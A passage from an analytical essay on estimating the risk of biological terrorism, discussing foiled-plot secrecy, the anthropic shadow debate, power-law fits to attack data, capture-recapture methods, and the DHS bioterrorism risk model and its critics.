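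Even on those figures, the death toll would have doubled or tripled without the authorities' interception rate of 78%. Preventing those deaths was a real achievement, but the number was nowhere near the "hundreds of thousands of lives" that former vice president Dick Cheney suggested in 2009. Mueller and Stewart's claim that terrorists are rare and inept is therefore compatible with effective policing.

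Mueller and Stewart also doubt that many foiled plots remain secret. They quote Marc Sageman, a terrorism specialist who followed the American plots from inside the intelligence community and had seen no significant plot that the authorities disrupted without disclosing it. He said the government went out of its way to take credit even for its own sting operations. Glenn Carle, a former senior CIA intelligence officer, dismissed the claim of many secret successes with an expletive. Dana Priest of the Washington Post asked officials who made the claim for examples, even in general terms, and received none.

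This testimony is stronger evidence than an official's boast, because former insiders gain little by saying that their old agencies had fewer successes. If Sageman is right, *v* was close to 1 for significant foiled plots in the United States, and few of them stayed secret. But he was speaking about terrorism in general, and agencies have an extra reason to keep a biological case secret if the details could help another attacker. The word "significant" may also exclude plots that police stopped early, and neither man could have known about attempts that nobody noticed. Carle had left the CIA by 2009, so his knowledge covers only the early part of the period.

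Defences can also discourage people from attempting an attack, which leaves no foiled plot to count. Mueller and Stewart accept that security has kept terrorists away from military bases and aircraft, but point out that shopping malls, trains and crowds remain easy to attack. Few people attack those either, so Mueller and Stewart conclude that deterrence cannot explain why terrorism is so rare.

The argument needs some adjustment for biological weapons, because someone who gives up on a biological attack when the materials are too hard to get may use a gun instead, and would then be recorded as an ordinary terrorist. Controls on dangerous microbes could therefore be preventing biological attacks without reducing terrorism overall. But ordinary terrorism is also rare in the United States, so probably few people there have switched from biological weapons to guns.

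### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers argue that a clean record is least reassuring for the worst catastrophes, because nobody would be left to record one. The title of *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) refers to this gap in the record. For example, geologists could never discover that a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit the Earth in the past million years, because humans would not exist if one had. The paper argues that the absence of such a crater therefore does not show that such impacts are very unlikely.

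Their simplest model has a single possible catastrophe, such as a giant volcanic eruption, which happens in a given period with probability *P* and which humanity survives with probability *Q*. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it happened, given that people exist today, is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, this comes to 1/11. Someone judging the risk from the past would expect a catastrophe in one period out of eleven, when the true figure is one in two, which Ćirković and colleagues note is 5.5 times higher. This factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so they say people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

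Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that this ignores the evidence from survival itself. If deadly eruptions were frequent, they would probably have killed everyone by now, so human survival is evidence that they are rare. Thomas accepts that a surviving species will usually find fewer eruptions in its past than the true rate would suggest, but shows that this bias and the evidence from survival cancel out.

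To illustrate the cancellation, suppose people look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions, a frequency of 1/11, when each eruption had a 90% chance of killing everyone. Surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times as probable if the true eruption rate is 1/11 per period as it is if the rate is 1/2. Among histories with survivors, finding exactly two eruptions is about 15 times as probable at the higher rate. Surviving and finding two eruptions is therefore more than 5,000 times (79,000 divided by 15) as probable at the lower rate. Thomas argues that Ćirković and colleagues account for what survivors tend to find but neglect how improbable survival was at the higher rate.

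Thomas compares the problem to estimating a coin's bias with a dog in the room that sometimes barks when it sees heads. The dog stays quiet. Before anyone counts the heads, its silence suggests there were few. Once someone has counted them, the silence adds no information about the bias, which should be estimated from the frequency of heads.

Defenders of the shadow can reply that the coin-tosser would still exist if the dog had barked, whereas nobody on Earth would exist after a fatal eruption. Thomas therefore imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's history and is in no danger from its volcanoes. The shadow does not affect her, because she could have found that life on Earth had died out. She should therefore estimate the eruption rate from how often eruptions have happened. People on Earth have the same information as Jill. They could not have found a fatal eruption in their past,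 but Thomas argues that this does not change what their evidence supports.

The intuition behind the shadow may come from cases like fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. If the net catches only large fish, we learn nothing about how many small ones are in the pond. But if somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is itself evidence that there are no small fish. Thomas argues that humanity's long survival is like the holes in this second net, because it is evidence about the danger before anyone examines the geological record.

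Thomas makes the same reply to a 2019 estimate of the natural extinction rate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and two colleagues. The estimate uses the formula for an empty record, with full visibility and *T* set to the 200,000 years humans have existed. Surviving that long is about a million times as probable if the annual chance of extinction is 1 in 100 million as if it is 7 in 100,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that any observers would have to find a long history behind them, so they tested a correction. Thomas thinks the correction is unnecessary, because a long history is evidence of safety even for people who could not have found a short one.

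The calculation about eruptions seems sound, but it depends on a disputed assumption. Eruptions affect how many people ever live, while coin tosses normally do not. Some philosophers think this difference matters when people reason about their own existence, and Thomas expects them to object to comparing eruptions to coin tosses. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay, also rejects the correction, but a warning at the top says the argument is extremely uncertain.

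The dispute makes almost no difference to how the record of biological terrorism should be read, because an attack that killed millions of people would still leave billions to record it. Even if a catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening and a 1% chance of then killing everyone, the correction proposed by Ćirković and colleagues would multiply the estimated risk by only about 1.01. They focus on natural hazards and note that deep history is generally a poor source of information about man-made ones.

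Secrecy has a much larger effect on the record of attempts. If only one attempt in ten becomes public (*v* = 0.1), correcting for the missing nine raises the estimate tenfold. Those attempts are missing for ordinary reasons, and someone knows about each of them, even if only the plotters.

The anthropic shadow could matter for an attack capable of killing everyone. If Thomas is right, the absence of such an attack is ordinary evidence that one is unlikely. But with 66 years and no such attack, the rule of three excludes only rates above about 4.5% a year, so a useful estimate would have to come from other evidence.

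## Estimating hidden attempts from visible events

To get a better estimate than an empty record allows, researchers have to start from events that somebody has counted. They have records of thousands of ordinary terrorist attacks, several overlapping lists of plots, and many hoaxes and threats. They can use each source to estimate something nobody has seen, but only by assuming that the unseen cases resemble the recorded ones in some particular way.

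### From small attacks to large ones

Seismologists can estimate how often a region will have a large earthquake, though they cannot predict individual ones. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up the Richter scale, so the many small ones on record indicate how often to expect a large one. JASON noted that building codes and insurers use such estimates, and tried the same approach on terrorism.

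The pattern behind it is a *power law*. The probability that an attack kills exactly *x* people is proportional to *x*^−*α*, and so, to a close approximation,

P(at least *x* deaths) ∝ *x*^−(*α* − 1)

The exponent *α* sets how quickly attacks become rarer as they get deadlier. If it is 2.38, attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are about 24 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100 (10^1.38 ≈ 24). A power law still allows far more extreme cases than a bell curve. As *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) points out, if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

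Clauset and colleagues' data on terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to mid-2006 included 9,101 deadly attacks. They fitted a power law with an exponent of 2.38 to the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people. JASON used this result to ask whether the September 2001 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people in the data, was an outlier.

JASON did not have the full details of the fit, so it read off the published graph that about one deadly attack in 10,000 should kill at least 1,100 people. The New York attack killed 2.5 times as many, and 2.5^−1.38 is 0.28, so about 0.28 attacks in 10,000 should be at least that deadly. Among 9,101 attacks, the expected number that deadly is 0.257, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.257), or about 23%. For the next decade JASON assumed 2,400 deadly attacks, which gives an expected number of 0.068 and a chance of at least one of about 7%.

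In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) repeated the calculation with better inputs and got 18%. They thought this was too low, because it implied that 4% of deadly attacks would kill at least ten people, when 7.5% had. When they used only the 994 attacks that killed at least ten, the estimate rose to 32%.

For their main estimate, they removed the New York attack from the data, drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to each sample and averaged the results. Power laws gave a 30% or 35% chance of an attack as deadly as New York's between 1968 and 2007, depending on where the fit began. Two other curves, which fall off faster at the extreme, gave 11% and 19%. They could not tell from the data which curve was right, but by all four estimates the attack was not a freak event, given how deadly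 smaller attacks had been.

The journal published several comments alongside "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events". In one, Mohler (2013) pointed out that Clauset and Woodard's forecasts for 2012–2021 ranged from 4% to 94%, mainly because nobody knew how many attacks there would be. He also refitted the data on bombings, from which they had estimated a 37% historical chance of such a deadly attack. Their power law fitted the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings poorly. When Mohler fitted a separate line to the 43 deadliest, the estimate fell to about 4%, though he accepted that 43 might be too few to rely on.

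Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data, for which they knew the true probability. In two of their six set-ups, ranges that should have contained it 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time.

White (2013) doubted that past frequencies are a good guide to rare human acts. In 1864 no American president had been assassinated, so a forecaster relying on the record would have predicted none for the next forty years, but three were killed by 1901. A forecaster who then extrapolated from those forty years would have expected five in the twentieth century, but there was one.

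In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard defended the power law on the grounds that a simple curve is less likely than a flexible one to fit noise. But they acknowledged that statistics has no clear rule for choosing between curves that fit the data but give different estimates for the largest events. A ninefold difference like the one Mohler found can therefore persist even with thousands of attacks on record, and far fewer biological attacks have been recorded.

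### The estimate for chemical and biological weapons

Clauset and Woodard also made separate estimates for different weapons. They estimated a probability of 0.023 (90% interval 0 to 0.085) that at least one chemical or biological attack worldwide would have killed 2,749 or more people between 1968 and 2007, given how often these attacks happened and how deadly they were. Spread evenly over the forty years, that is about 0.06% a year, or 0.2% at the top of the interval. The estimate excludes smaller attacks, and Clauset and Woodard urge strong caution about using their weapon figures as forecasts.

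The number is based on very few attacks. In an earlier version of the same database, Clauset and colleagues found only 19 chemical or biological attacks that injured or killed anyone. One of them, Aum Shinrikyo's nerve-gas attack in Tokyo, accounted for 5,012 of the roughly 5,200 deaths and injuries, though they warn that this count is too high. The other 18 averaged about 11 casualties.

Clauset and Woodard counted only attacks that killed somebody, which excludes most of the biological evidence, including Aum's ten biological attacks and the Rajneeshees' restaurant poisonings. Their estimate therefore probably reflects chemical attacks more than biological ones.

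The interval is also narrower than the real uncertainty because it does not account for the possibility that the next attack will be of a kind missing from the data. It reflects chance variation among the recorded attacks, since each random sample omits any given attack about 37% of the time. With so few attacks, omitting the deadliest can change the fitted curve a great deal.

Clauset and Woodard's method can extrapolate too far. It gives a 0.9% chance that a knife attack would have killed at least 2,749 people in those forty years. Mohler asked whether every type of weapon could kill on the scale that the fitted curves allow, and knives surely could not. The method could instead underestimate the risk from biological weapons, because a contagious disease can keep spreading after an attack. JASON warned that a type of attack too rare to have appeared in the data, such as terrorist use of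 a nuclear weapon, could still be more common than the curve suggests. The 2.3% figure may therefore be too high or too low, and it is weak evidence about biological terrorism.

### When police stop the larger plots

Gill (2013) pointed out that the data leave out foiled plots, a problem for every type of weapon. Clauset and Woodard accept that their results depend on the prevention in place at the time. Leaving out foiled plots has little effect on an estimate of how often large attacks occur, as long as prevention stays the same, but it can badly distort an estimate of how many are attempted.

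A large plot usually needs more people and more time than a small one, which gives the police more chances to discover it. Suppose the share of plots that get through falls from 80% for small plots to about 13% for the largest. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Deaths the plot could cause | Plots | Share that get through | Attacks on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–99 | 900 | 80% | 720 |
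| 100–999 | 90 | 32% | 29 |
| 1,000–9,999 | 9 | 12.8% | 1.2 |

Plots become ten times rarer with each row, which is a power law with an exponent of 2, while recorded attacks become 25 times rarer, which is a power law with an exponent of 2.4. That is almost exactly the exponent found for real attacks. A power law would fit the recorded attacks so well that no statistical test of the fit would reveal that larger plots were missing.

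An analyst who knew that police stopped a fifth of the small plots, and assumed the same of large ones, would infer one or two plots in the last row instead of nine. If the share of large plots that police stopped really fell to a fifth, the number of the deadliest attacks would rise from about one to seven. The number of small attacks would not change, so an analyst tracking only those would have no warning of the rise.

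Clauset and colleagues suggested that foiling might even be the reason terrorist attacks follow a power law. In their simplified model, the number of people a plot could kill grows exponentially with planning time, while the chance that it goes ahead shrinks exponentially, because at each stage the police may step in or the plotters may give up. Let the potential death toll grow at a rate *g*, and let plots end early at a rate *h*. After a time *t* the toll is exp(*gt*) and the share of plots still going is exp(−*ht*). Eliminating *t* gives

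P(at least *x* deaths) = *x*^−(*h*/*g*)

This is a power law with *α* = 1 + *h*/*g*. An exponent of 2.38 would mean that *h* is 1.38 times *g*. If *h* then fell by a fifth, the share of attacks that killed at least 2,749 people would rise about ninefold.

Clauset and colleagues call this a toy model and admit that its assumptions are unrealistic. Nobody has measured either rate. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset, 2009) offers another explanation, in which terrorist cells merge and break up, and predicts an exponent of 2.5. Both explanations can produce roughly the observed exponent, so the exponent is poor evidence for either. But the toy model does show that a smooth pattern in recorded attacks is compatible with many foiled plots, and that the deadliest attacks could be the most sensitive to weaker defences.

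### Overlapping lists

*Capture–recapture* estimates the number of missing cases from the overlap between two lists. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and tag some fish in a lake, release them, and later make a second catch. If a third of the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. With *n*₁ cases on one list, *n*₂ on the other and *n*₁₂ on both,

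estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *n*₁₂

The formula assumes that the lists are independent and that every case is equally likely to be on a given list (*Inferring the size of the causal universe*, 2018). Researchers have also used the method to count the victims of wars and terrorist attacks by matching identities across sources (*Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data*, 2022).

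Suppose a country has had 100 foiled plots, of which a newspaper archive covers 40 and a set of court records covers 30. If the two sources are independent, about 40% of the court cases, or 12, will also be in the newspapers. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap then gives an estimate of 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 plots, although the two sources together cover only 58.

Now suppose the people who compile the court list add 14 cases they read about in the newspapers. Their list grows to 44 and the overlap to 26, so the estimate falls to 68. The larger overlap makes both lists look more complete than they are.

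The estimate is even less accurate when some plots cannot appear on either list. If 50 of the 100 plots ended before anyone noticed them, the method can estimate only the other 50.

| Lists (100 plots in reality) | Newspapers | Courts | Both | Different plots seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40 | 30 | 12 | 58 | 100 |
| Court list copies 14 cases | 40 | 44 | 26 | 58 | 68 |
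| 50 plots invisible to both | 20 | 15 | 6 | 29 | 50 |

Even the two faulty estimates are closer to the truth than a count of the observed plots. If the only problems are that sources copy from each other and miss the same plots, a researcher can treat the estimate as a rough minimum.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. A plot may appear in the newspapers as a terrorist case and in the court records under the name of an ordinary offence, as happened with the ricin charge in Michigan. If researchers failed to match 4 of the 12 shared cases in the first row, they would estimate 150 plots instead of 100. The estimate is also too high when one list is compiled to exclude cases on the other, for example if an agency kept a secret register only of cases that had not reached the press.

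Known biological plots are also so few that a single doubtful match between lists can change the estimate by a factor of two. If one list has eight cases, another has six, and two cases are on both, the estimate is 24. One more match would make it 16, and one fewer would make it 48.

Having more lists helps researchers detect copying, because they can see which pairs overlap more than the others. But extra lists cannot reveal cases that are missing from every list. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019) stresses that any such estimate depends on how well a model fitted to recorded cases describes the unrecorded ones. Adding lists also divides the data among more combinations. With six lists, a victim can appear in any of 63 combinations, many of which may be empty. Researchers can merge lists to reduce the number of combinations, but they lose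 information and have to make stronger assumptions.

The public databases of terrorist events are poorly suited to this method. START's list is not independent, because START checks it against other sources, and nearly all the databases miss classified cases. At best, an estimate based on them would include only the plots that could have become public.

Governments could make a better estimate from their own files. A police force that works from local tips and an intelligence service that works from foreign sources could each list the plots it discovered before hearing of them from the other, so that neither list copied the other. A cleared official could match the lists and publish only three totals, one for each list and one for the overlap. The estimate would still miss plots that neither agency could have noticed, and some of the agencies' suspects might never have been real plotters.

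### Hoaxes, threats and failed attempts

Safety engineers often picture accidents as a pyramid, with many minor ones at the bottom and a few catastrophes at the top. Small accidents share causes with large ones, so preventing the small ones tends to prevent the large ones too. JASON proposed looking for a similar structure in biological terrorism. Researchers would collect data on hoaxes, expressions of intent and the acquisition of restricted materials, and test how closely these were related to failed attempts and small attacks. If the relationship held, they could extend it to a rare and devastating attack.

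The Maryland data contain part of such a pyramid, with 130 attempts to obtain a biological weapon, of which 26 succeeded. No biological attack by terrorists is known to have killed hundreds of people. The chance that a group with a weapon carries out such an attack could be anything up to about 11%, by the usual method for estimating the probability of events that have not yet happened. Better data on precursors would improve estimates for the lower part of the pyramid, but the chance of going from a weapon to a catastrophe would remain almost unconstrained.

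JASON itself asked how anyone could know that a large attack would come from the same distribution as the small events. We have good reason to doubt that it would when the small events are hoaxes. Hoaxers seldom have a biological agent, and news coverage alone can increase the number of hoaxes, as it did in 1998. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters was a government scientist, and counting hoaxes is unlikely to help identify someone like that.

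Failed attempts are more promising because the people behind them have intent and some ability. JASON pointed out that Aum Shinrikyo's failure with anthrax in 1993 came two years before its nerve-gas attack. But the failure became known only because of that attack, so it could not have served as a warning. A database built from such cases would also make failure look like a much stronger predictor of later violence than it is, because it would miss groups that failed and gave up.

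Groups may also mislead observers. Some hide their work, while others exaggerate it to impress rivals or supporters, as JASON thought Iraq might have done under Saddam Hussein. JASON responded by concentrating on the middle of the pyramid, which has a modest number of genuine events. This seems sensible, because a threat is much easier to fake than an attempt that leaves physical evidence.

Even a real statistical relationship between precursor events and attacks might do little to identify the next attacker. JASON compared precursors to small tremors, some of which come before a large earthquake. Seismologists can tell which ones those were only afterwards. In the late 1990s China had more than thirty widely publicised earthquake warnings, none of them accurate, and the evacuations were so costly that the government introduced penalties for mistakes. Precursor data could still help estimate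 how many serious attempts to expect in a decade, which is an easier task.

### What can still be tested

JASON concluded that it is "simply not possible to validate" predictive models of rare events that have not occurred, and that nobody should rely on unvalidated models. It rejected the suggestion that the threat's urgency justified relaxing normal scientific standards. JASON is right about a model's final estimate for catastrophic biological attacks, which no observation so far can confirm. But researchers can test many of the assumptions behind that estimate.

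Researchers can check, for example, whether a curve fitted to past attacks predicts the sizes of new ones. JASON stressed that such a test works properly only once. A researcher who adjusts the model after seeing the result and retests it on the same data is no longer testing it on new data. Researchers should also check whether small changes to the inputs produce large changes in the answer. Mohler ran this kind of test by refitting the bombing data, and the original estimate did badly.

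Researchers can also test a model against a past surprise. Clauset and Woodard fitted their power law to attacks before 1998 and estimated a 48% chance of an attack as deadly as September 11 in New York over the forty-year period. This suggests that someone using the method in 1998 would have taken the danger seriously. The result is less impressive than a real forecast because they chose the method and the question after the attack happened. The early data were also mainly from international attacks, which tended to be deadlier.

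Waiting for new events is a slow way to decide between models. If attacks continued at their 2007 rate, Clauset and Woodard's power law gave a 46% chance of another attack at least as deadly as 9/11 between 2012 and 2021, while the lowest forecast from their other models was 19%. A decade without such an attack would be only 1.5 times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher one. Biological attacks are much less probable, so even a century of data might not be enough to choose between models.

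Estimates of hidden plots are easier to test because governments eventually declassify files. In the example with independent lists, the newspapers and courts together had 58 of an estimated 100 plots. If a government later declassified a third, independent list, about 42% of its plots should be new. In the example where the court list included plots copied from the newspapers, the estimate of 68 would imply that only about 15% should be new. Researchers would instead find that about 42% were new, and would know their estimate had been too low.

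The same test would not detect a blind spot shared by all three lists. If another 50 plots were invisible to everyone, researchers would have seen 29 of an estimated 50 and would again expect 42% of the third list to be new. They would find 42%, even though the estimate would leave out half the plots.

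## Government risk models and expert surveys

Governments have to set budgets for biological defence long before anyone can test the estimates of hidden plots. When they lack data on how often events occur, they ask specialists to estimate the probabilities (*expert elicitation*) and often feed the answers into a model.

Governments faced this difficulty before they had risk models. Okutani describes a committee of American scientists that assessed the danger of biological warfare in 1942. The scientists knew a great deal about the weapons but had almost no information about enemy programmes. They estimated what biological weapons might do and whether they were technically feasible, but not how likely anyone was to use them. American and British officials also assumed that their enemies had already done whatever the Allies were doing. In fact, Germany had no such programme, and the Allied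 effort was larger and more sophisticated than anything in Germany or Japan.

### A model from nuclear safety

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to include the enemy in its risk model. A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments of the biological threat, and the department delivered its first bioterrorism risk assessment to the White House on 31 January 2006. Battelle, a research contractor, had completed it in nine months. Because the results are classified, most of what outsiders know about the model comes from a review the department commissioned, in particular the chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* by the National Research Council, the part of the US National Academies that advises the government on science.

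The method, *probabilistic risk assessment*, comes from the study of nuclear reactors. A serious reactor accident usually needs several things to go wrong in turn. Too few such accidents have happened for engineers to estimate their frequency directly, but pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to know roughly how often each does. They can multiply the probabilities along each chain of failures to estimate how often the whole chain will occur. DHS said it based its own model on the American nuclear regulator's accident studies.

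The department's version splits a biological attack into 17 stages, beginning with how often terrorists start an attempt. Some stages are choices by the terrorists and others are chances for the authorities to detect or stop them. Each stage has several possible outcomes, and the probability of each outcome can depend on what happened earlier. A complete path through the tree is a *scenario*. For each scenario, the model multiplies together the probabilities along the path and the number of deaths the scenario would cause, then adds up the results.

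DHS built a separate tree of scenarios for each of 28 biological agents. In theory a single tree could have about 350 million paths, but many end early because the plotters fail or get caught. The trees in the assessment ranged from 1,184 to 192,928 scenarios. Once terrorists have chosen a particular agent, a typical scenario might have a probability of one in ten billion and cause tens of thousands of deaths. It would add a few millionths of a death to the expected total, which is the sum of a great many such contributions.

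Engineers can use a valve's failure record to estimate how often it will fail, but most terrorists who try to get biological weapons have no such record. The model therefore started with four possible attack frequencies, each with its own probability, based on specialists' opinions, which may have been well informed. Accounts differ on who the specialists were. The council found documents indicating that most of them worked for Battelle. DHS (2008), replying to a draft of the review, said that intelligence agency analysts had provided the probabilities for terrorists' decisions after discussing what terrorists want and how they choose. Both accounts could be true of different parts of the tree.

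### An error in the first branch

A three-stage tree shows why that matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that terrorists make one attempt a year, 20% of attempts escape interception, and 5% of those cause a mass-casualty attack that kills 10,000 people. The model then predicts 1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 such attacks a year. The table changes only the number of attempts per year.

| Attempts per year | Mass-casualty attacks per year | Average interval | Average deaths per year |
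|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 years | 10 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 years | 100 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 years | 1,000 |

An error in the first branch passes straight through to the result, because nothing later in the tree can correct it. Careful work on the other stages does little to help. Say the experts' range for the number of attempts runs from a tenth of their best guess to ten times it, while their ranges for the other two numbers run only from half to double. If the errors are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

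√(1² + 0.30² + 0.30²) ≈ 1.09

Since 10^1.09 is about 12, the final answer could be wrong by a factor of 12 in either direction. Perfect knowledge of the later stages would reduce that only to a factor of 10. Adding 14 more stages makes the tree look more thorough but adds no information about how many people are trying.

The department avoided much of this problem by circulating a ranking within the government instead of a forecast. It divided the risk from each agent by the total risk from all of them, so the shares added up to 1. If two agents are responsible for 75 and 25 expected deaths a year, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If the true number of attempts is ten times higher for both, the expected deaths rise to 750 and 250, but the shares stay the same.

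A ranking like this can help an official decide which vaccine to develop first, but not how much to spend on vaccines altogether. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticized the model for not showing how worried the country should be about biological terrorism compared with other threats, including natural disease. The National Research Council pointed out that if better detection and quarantine cut the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of the published shares would change.

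DHS replied that its customers wanted the results scaled this way. White House and department officials had told the committee they were interested in relative risk, and the department could easily remove the scaling. That is a fair answer to the charge of bad mathematics, but it means that the reported results of the government's most elaborate model of biological terrorism gave no information about the base rate.

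The ranking also depended on expert opinion about which agents terrorists would choose. The council noted that three of the 28 agents accounted for about 80% of the probability of selection. It wanted the department to show these judgements next to the final results, so that readers could see whether an agent ranked high because it was dangerous or because the experts expected terrorists to pick it.

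### The review and the reply

The council's committee published its final report in September 2008, recommending that nobody base decisions on the model until the department had corrected it. The committee's interim report had been much less critical, calling the method adequate but incomplete.

The National Research Council objected mainly to how the model treated terrorists' choices. Unlike a valve that might fail, terrorists can watch what a government does and change their plans. The council therefore held that the analysis should calculate the probability of each choice from what terrorists want and what defences they face, rather than use probabilities that experts guessed in advance. With fixed inputs, the modelled terrorists would choose an agent just as often even if new research showed it was far less harmful than previously thought.

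DHS answered that its analysts had already taken the enemy's intelligence into account when they estimated probabilities. It also criticized the committee's proposed alternatives, in which terrorists choose whichever attack does the most damage. Terrorists would have to know which attack that was, and even the US government, after a decade of modelling, could not always predict an attack's consequences. Their choice would depend on the damage they *expected* to do, and the department had even less information about that.

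The historical cases support the department's view on this point. Aum Shinrikyo carried out ten biological attacks and none worked, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that attackers always find the best plan. The committee accepted that its approach would give a deliberately cautious estimate of the risk and would not predict what terrorists will do. Such an estimate is useful for testing defences, but it is not the probability of an attack. Still, the committee was right that fixed probabilities are a poor guide to what happens after defences change.

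A second dispute concerned a formula for repeated attacks. If a group that has succeeded once has a probability *p* of succeeding again before anyone stops it, and the same probability each time after that, the expected number of attacks is 1 + *p* + *p*² + ..., which comes to

1/(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.9, that is 10 attacks. The formula in the department's report gave 1.25, and a corrected version that its contractor sent later gave 91. DHS accepted that this was a mistake, the only real one it could find in the committee's list. It argued that the mistake had no effect on the ranking, because the number of repeated attacks multiplied the risk from every agent and cancelled out when the results were scaled, a step the committee disliked.

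DHS and the committee also disagreed about how to record experts' uncertainty. DHS had asked experts for a range of values for each probability, with a weight for each value. The committee proved that this was unnecessary for calculating expected deaths, because only the average of the range affects the result. An expert who thinks there is an even chance of 0.1 or 1.9 attempts a year gives the same expected total as one who is certain there will be 1. DHS replied that its readers needed to see the difference between those two experts. Both were right, since they were answering different questions, but an official who sees only the average could easily mistake a wild guess for a well-supported estimate.

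Other parts of the dispute are harder for an outsider to judge. The committee criticised DHS's model of how disease spreads as too complicated for the available data. DHS said that the committee had reviewed a model planned for 2008, and that the 2006 assessment had used that type of model for only six of the 28 agents. DHS also complained, reasonably, that the academics who peer-reviewed the committee's report could not have caught such mistakes because they were not allowed to read the assessment, though DHS itself was keeping it classified.

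To support its case, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, poll other specialists and survey the literature. They found the use of probabilities for terrorists' decisions reasonable at best and scientifically debatable at worst. DHS also reported that a second, simpler analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities. This gives some reassurance about the calculations, but if both analyses used the same people's opinions, it gives much less reassurance about those opinions. After the review came out, DHS promised to adopt all recommendations that were "credible, substantiated and actionable", but it could decide for itself which ones met those criteria.

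### Attackers who do their own research

The argument then moved to the academic journals, with some of the same people on each side. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the department's general approach. Bennett had managed the bioterrorism assessment. They treated the expected loss from an attack as a useful first indicator of risk, and calculated it as

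risk = P(attack) × P(success, if attacked) × consequences

They argued that all probabilities depend on what the person estimating them knows, whether the event is a terrorist attack, an earthquake or a machine failure. An analyst who learns something new about terrorists can revise the probabilities in the usual way.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can learn what a risk assessment predicts and change their plans. Brown had served on the National Research Council's committee. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns the ranking, avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, and picks the one in the middle. This makes the ranking wrong. Any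 other ranking would also have been wrong, because the attacker would have picked whichever attack was in the middle.

This example works only if the attacker can see the ranking, and the department kept its rankings classified. Brown and Cox therefore gave another that works even if the defender's files stay secret. An attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if there is no defense against it. The defender can concentrate on one plan, which reduces the deaths from a successful attack of that kind to 100,000, or protect partly against both, which reduces the deaths from either to 200,000.

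If the attacker has to choose on these odds, he will choose B, and the defender should devote all its resources to stopping B. But the attacker may be able to find out first whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that he learns it would, in which case he uses B and succeeds. Otherwise he switches to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected deaths are as follows.

| Defence | Attacker cannot check plan B | Attacker can check plan B |
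|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| All against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

When the attacker can check, splitting the defence saves 576,000 lives on average and concentrating it saves 540,000. The best defence has changed, although the defender has learned nothing new about either plan. A defender who doesn't know which column applies can compare the worst result in each row, which is 180,000 deaths for the concentrated defence and 144,000 for the split one, so splitting is safer. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of choice, known as *robust optimisation*, over relying only on a single set of probabilities.

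Brown and Cox go too far when they describe the defender's risk as lowest if the attacker can check both plans. That attacker will attack only when at least one plan would work, so the probability of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, but every attack succeeds. An attacker who couldn't check either plan would always attack and succeed 60% of the time. Checking therefore makes an attack less likely but a successful attack more likely. An agency that judged its progress by the number of plots could make the same mistake.

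Brown and Cox also show how a record of past attacks can mislead. In their invented data, elite teams succeeded in 50% of their type A attacks and 91% of their type B attacks, while ordinary members succeeded in 5% and 10%. Type B was therefore the more successful choice for both groups. But type A had the higher overall success rate, 46% against 11%, because elite teams mostly used type A and ordinary members carried out nearly all of the type B attacks. A defender looking only at the overall rates would think type A was the greater danger, but if better defences against A pushed the elite teams towards B, more attacks would succeed.

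Real data have the same problem. The Maryland data, in which terrorists obtained a weapon in 20% of biological attempts, combine organised groups with lone individuals who may have known very little about what they were doing. If the proportion of groups to individuals changes, the success rate will change even if each kind of plotter is as capable as before.

Experts' probabilities may still be useful despite these objections. An analyst can include the attacker's research in the model by adding more probabilities, as Brown and Cox did. Their examples also give the attacker unusually good information. Someone planning a bombing can visit the target and look at the guards, but a group working on a biological weapon may not learn that it doesn't work until after the attack, if at all. Their argument is strongest where defences are visible and alternatives are easy to compare. For biological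 terrorism, its main lesson is about the first branch of the tree, the number of attempts. That number depends partly on what governments do, so an estimate that was right last year may be wrong after a new programme or a budget cut.

### What became of the assessments

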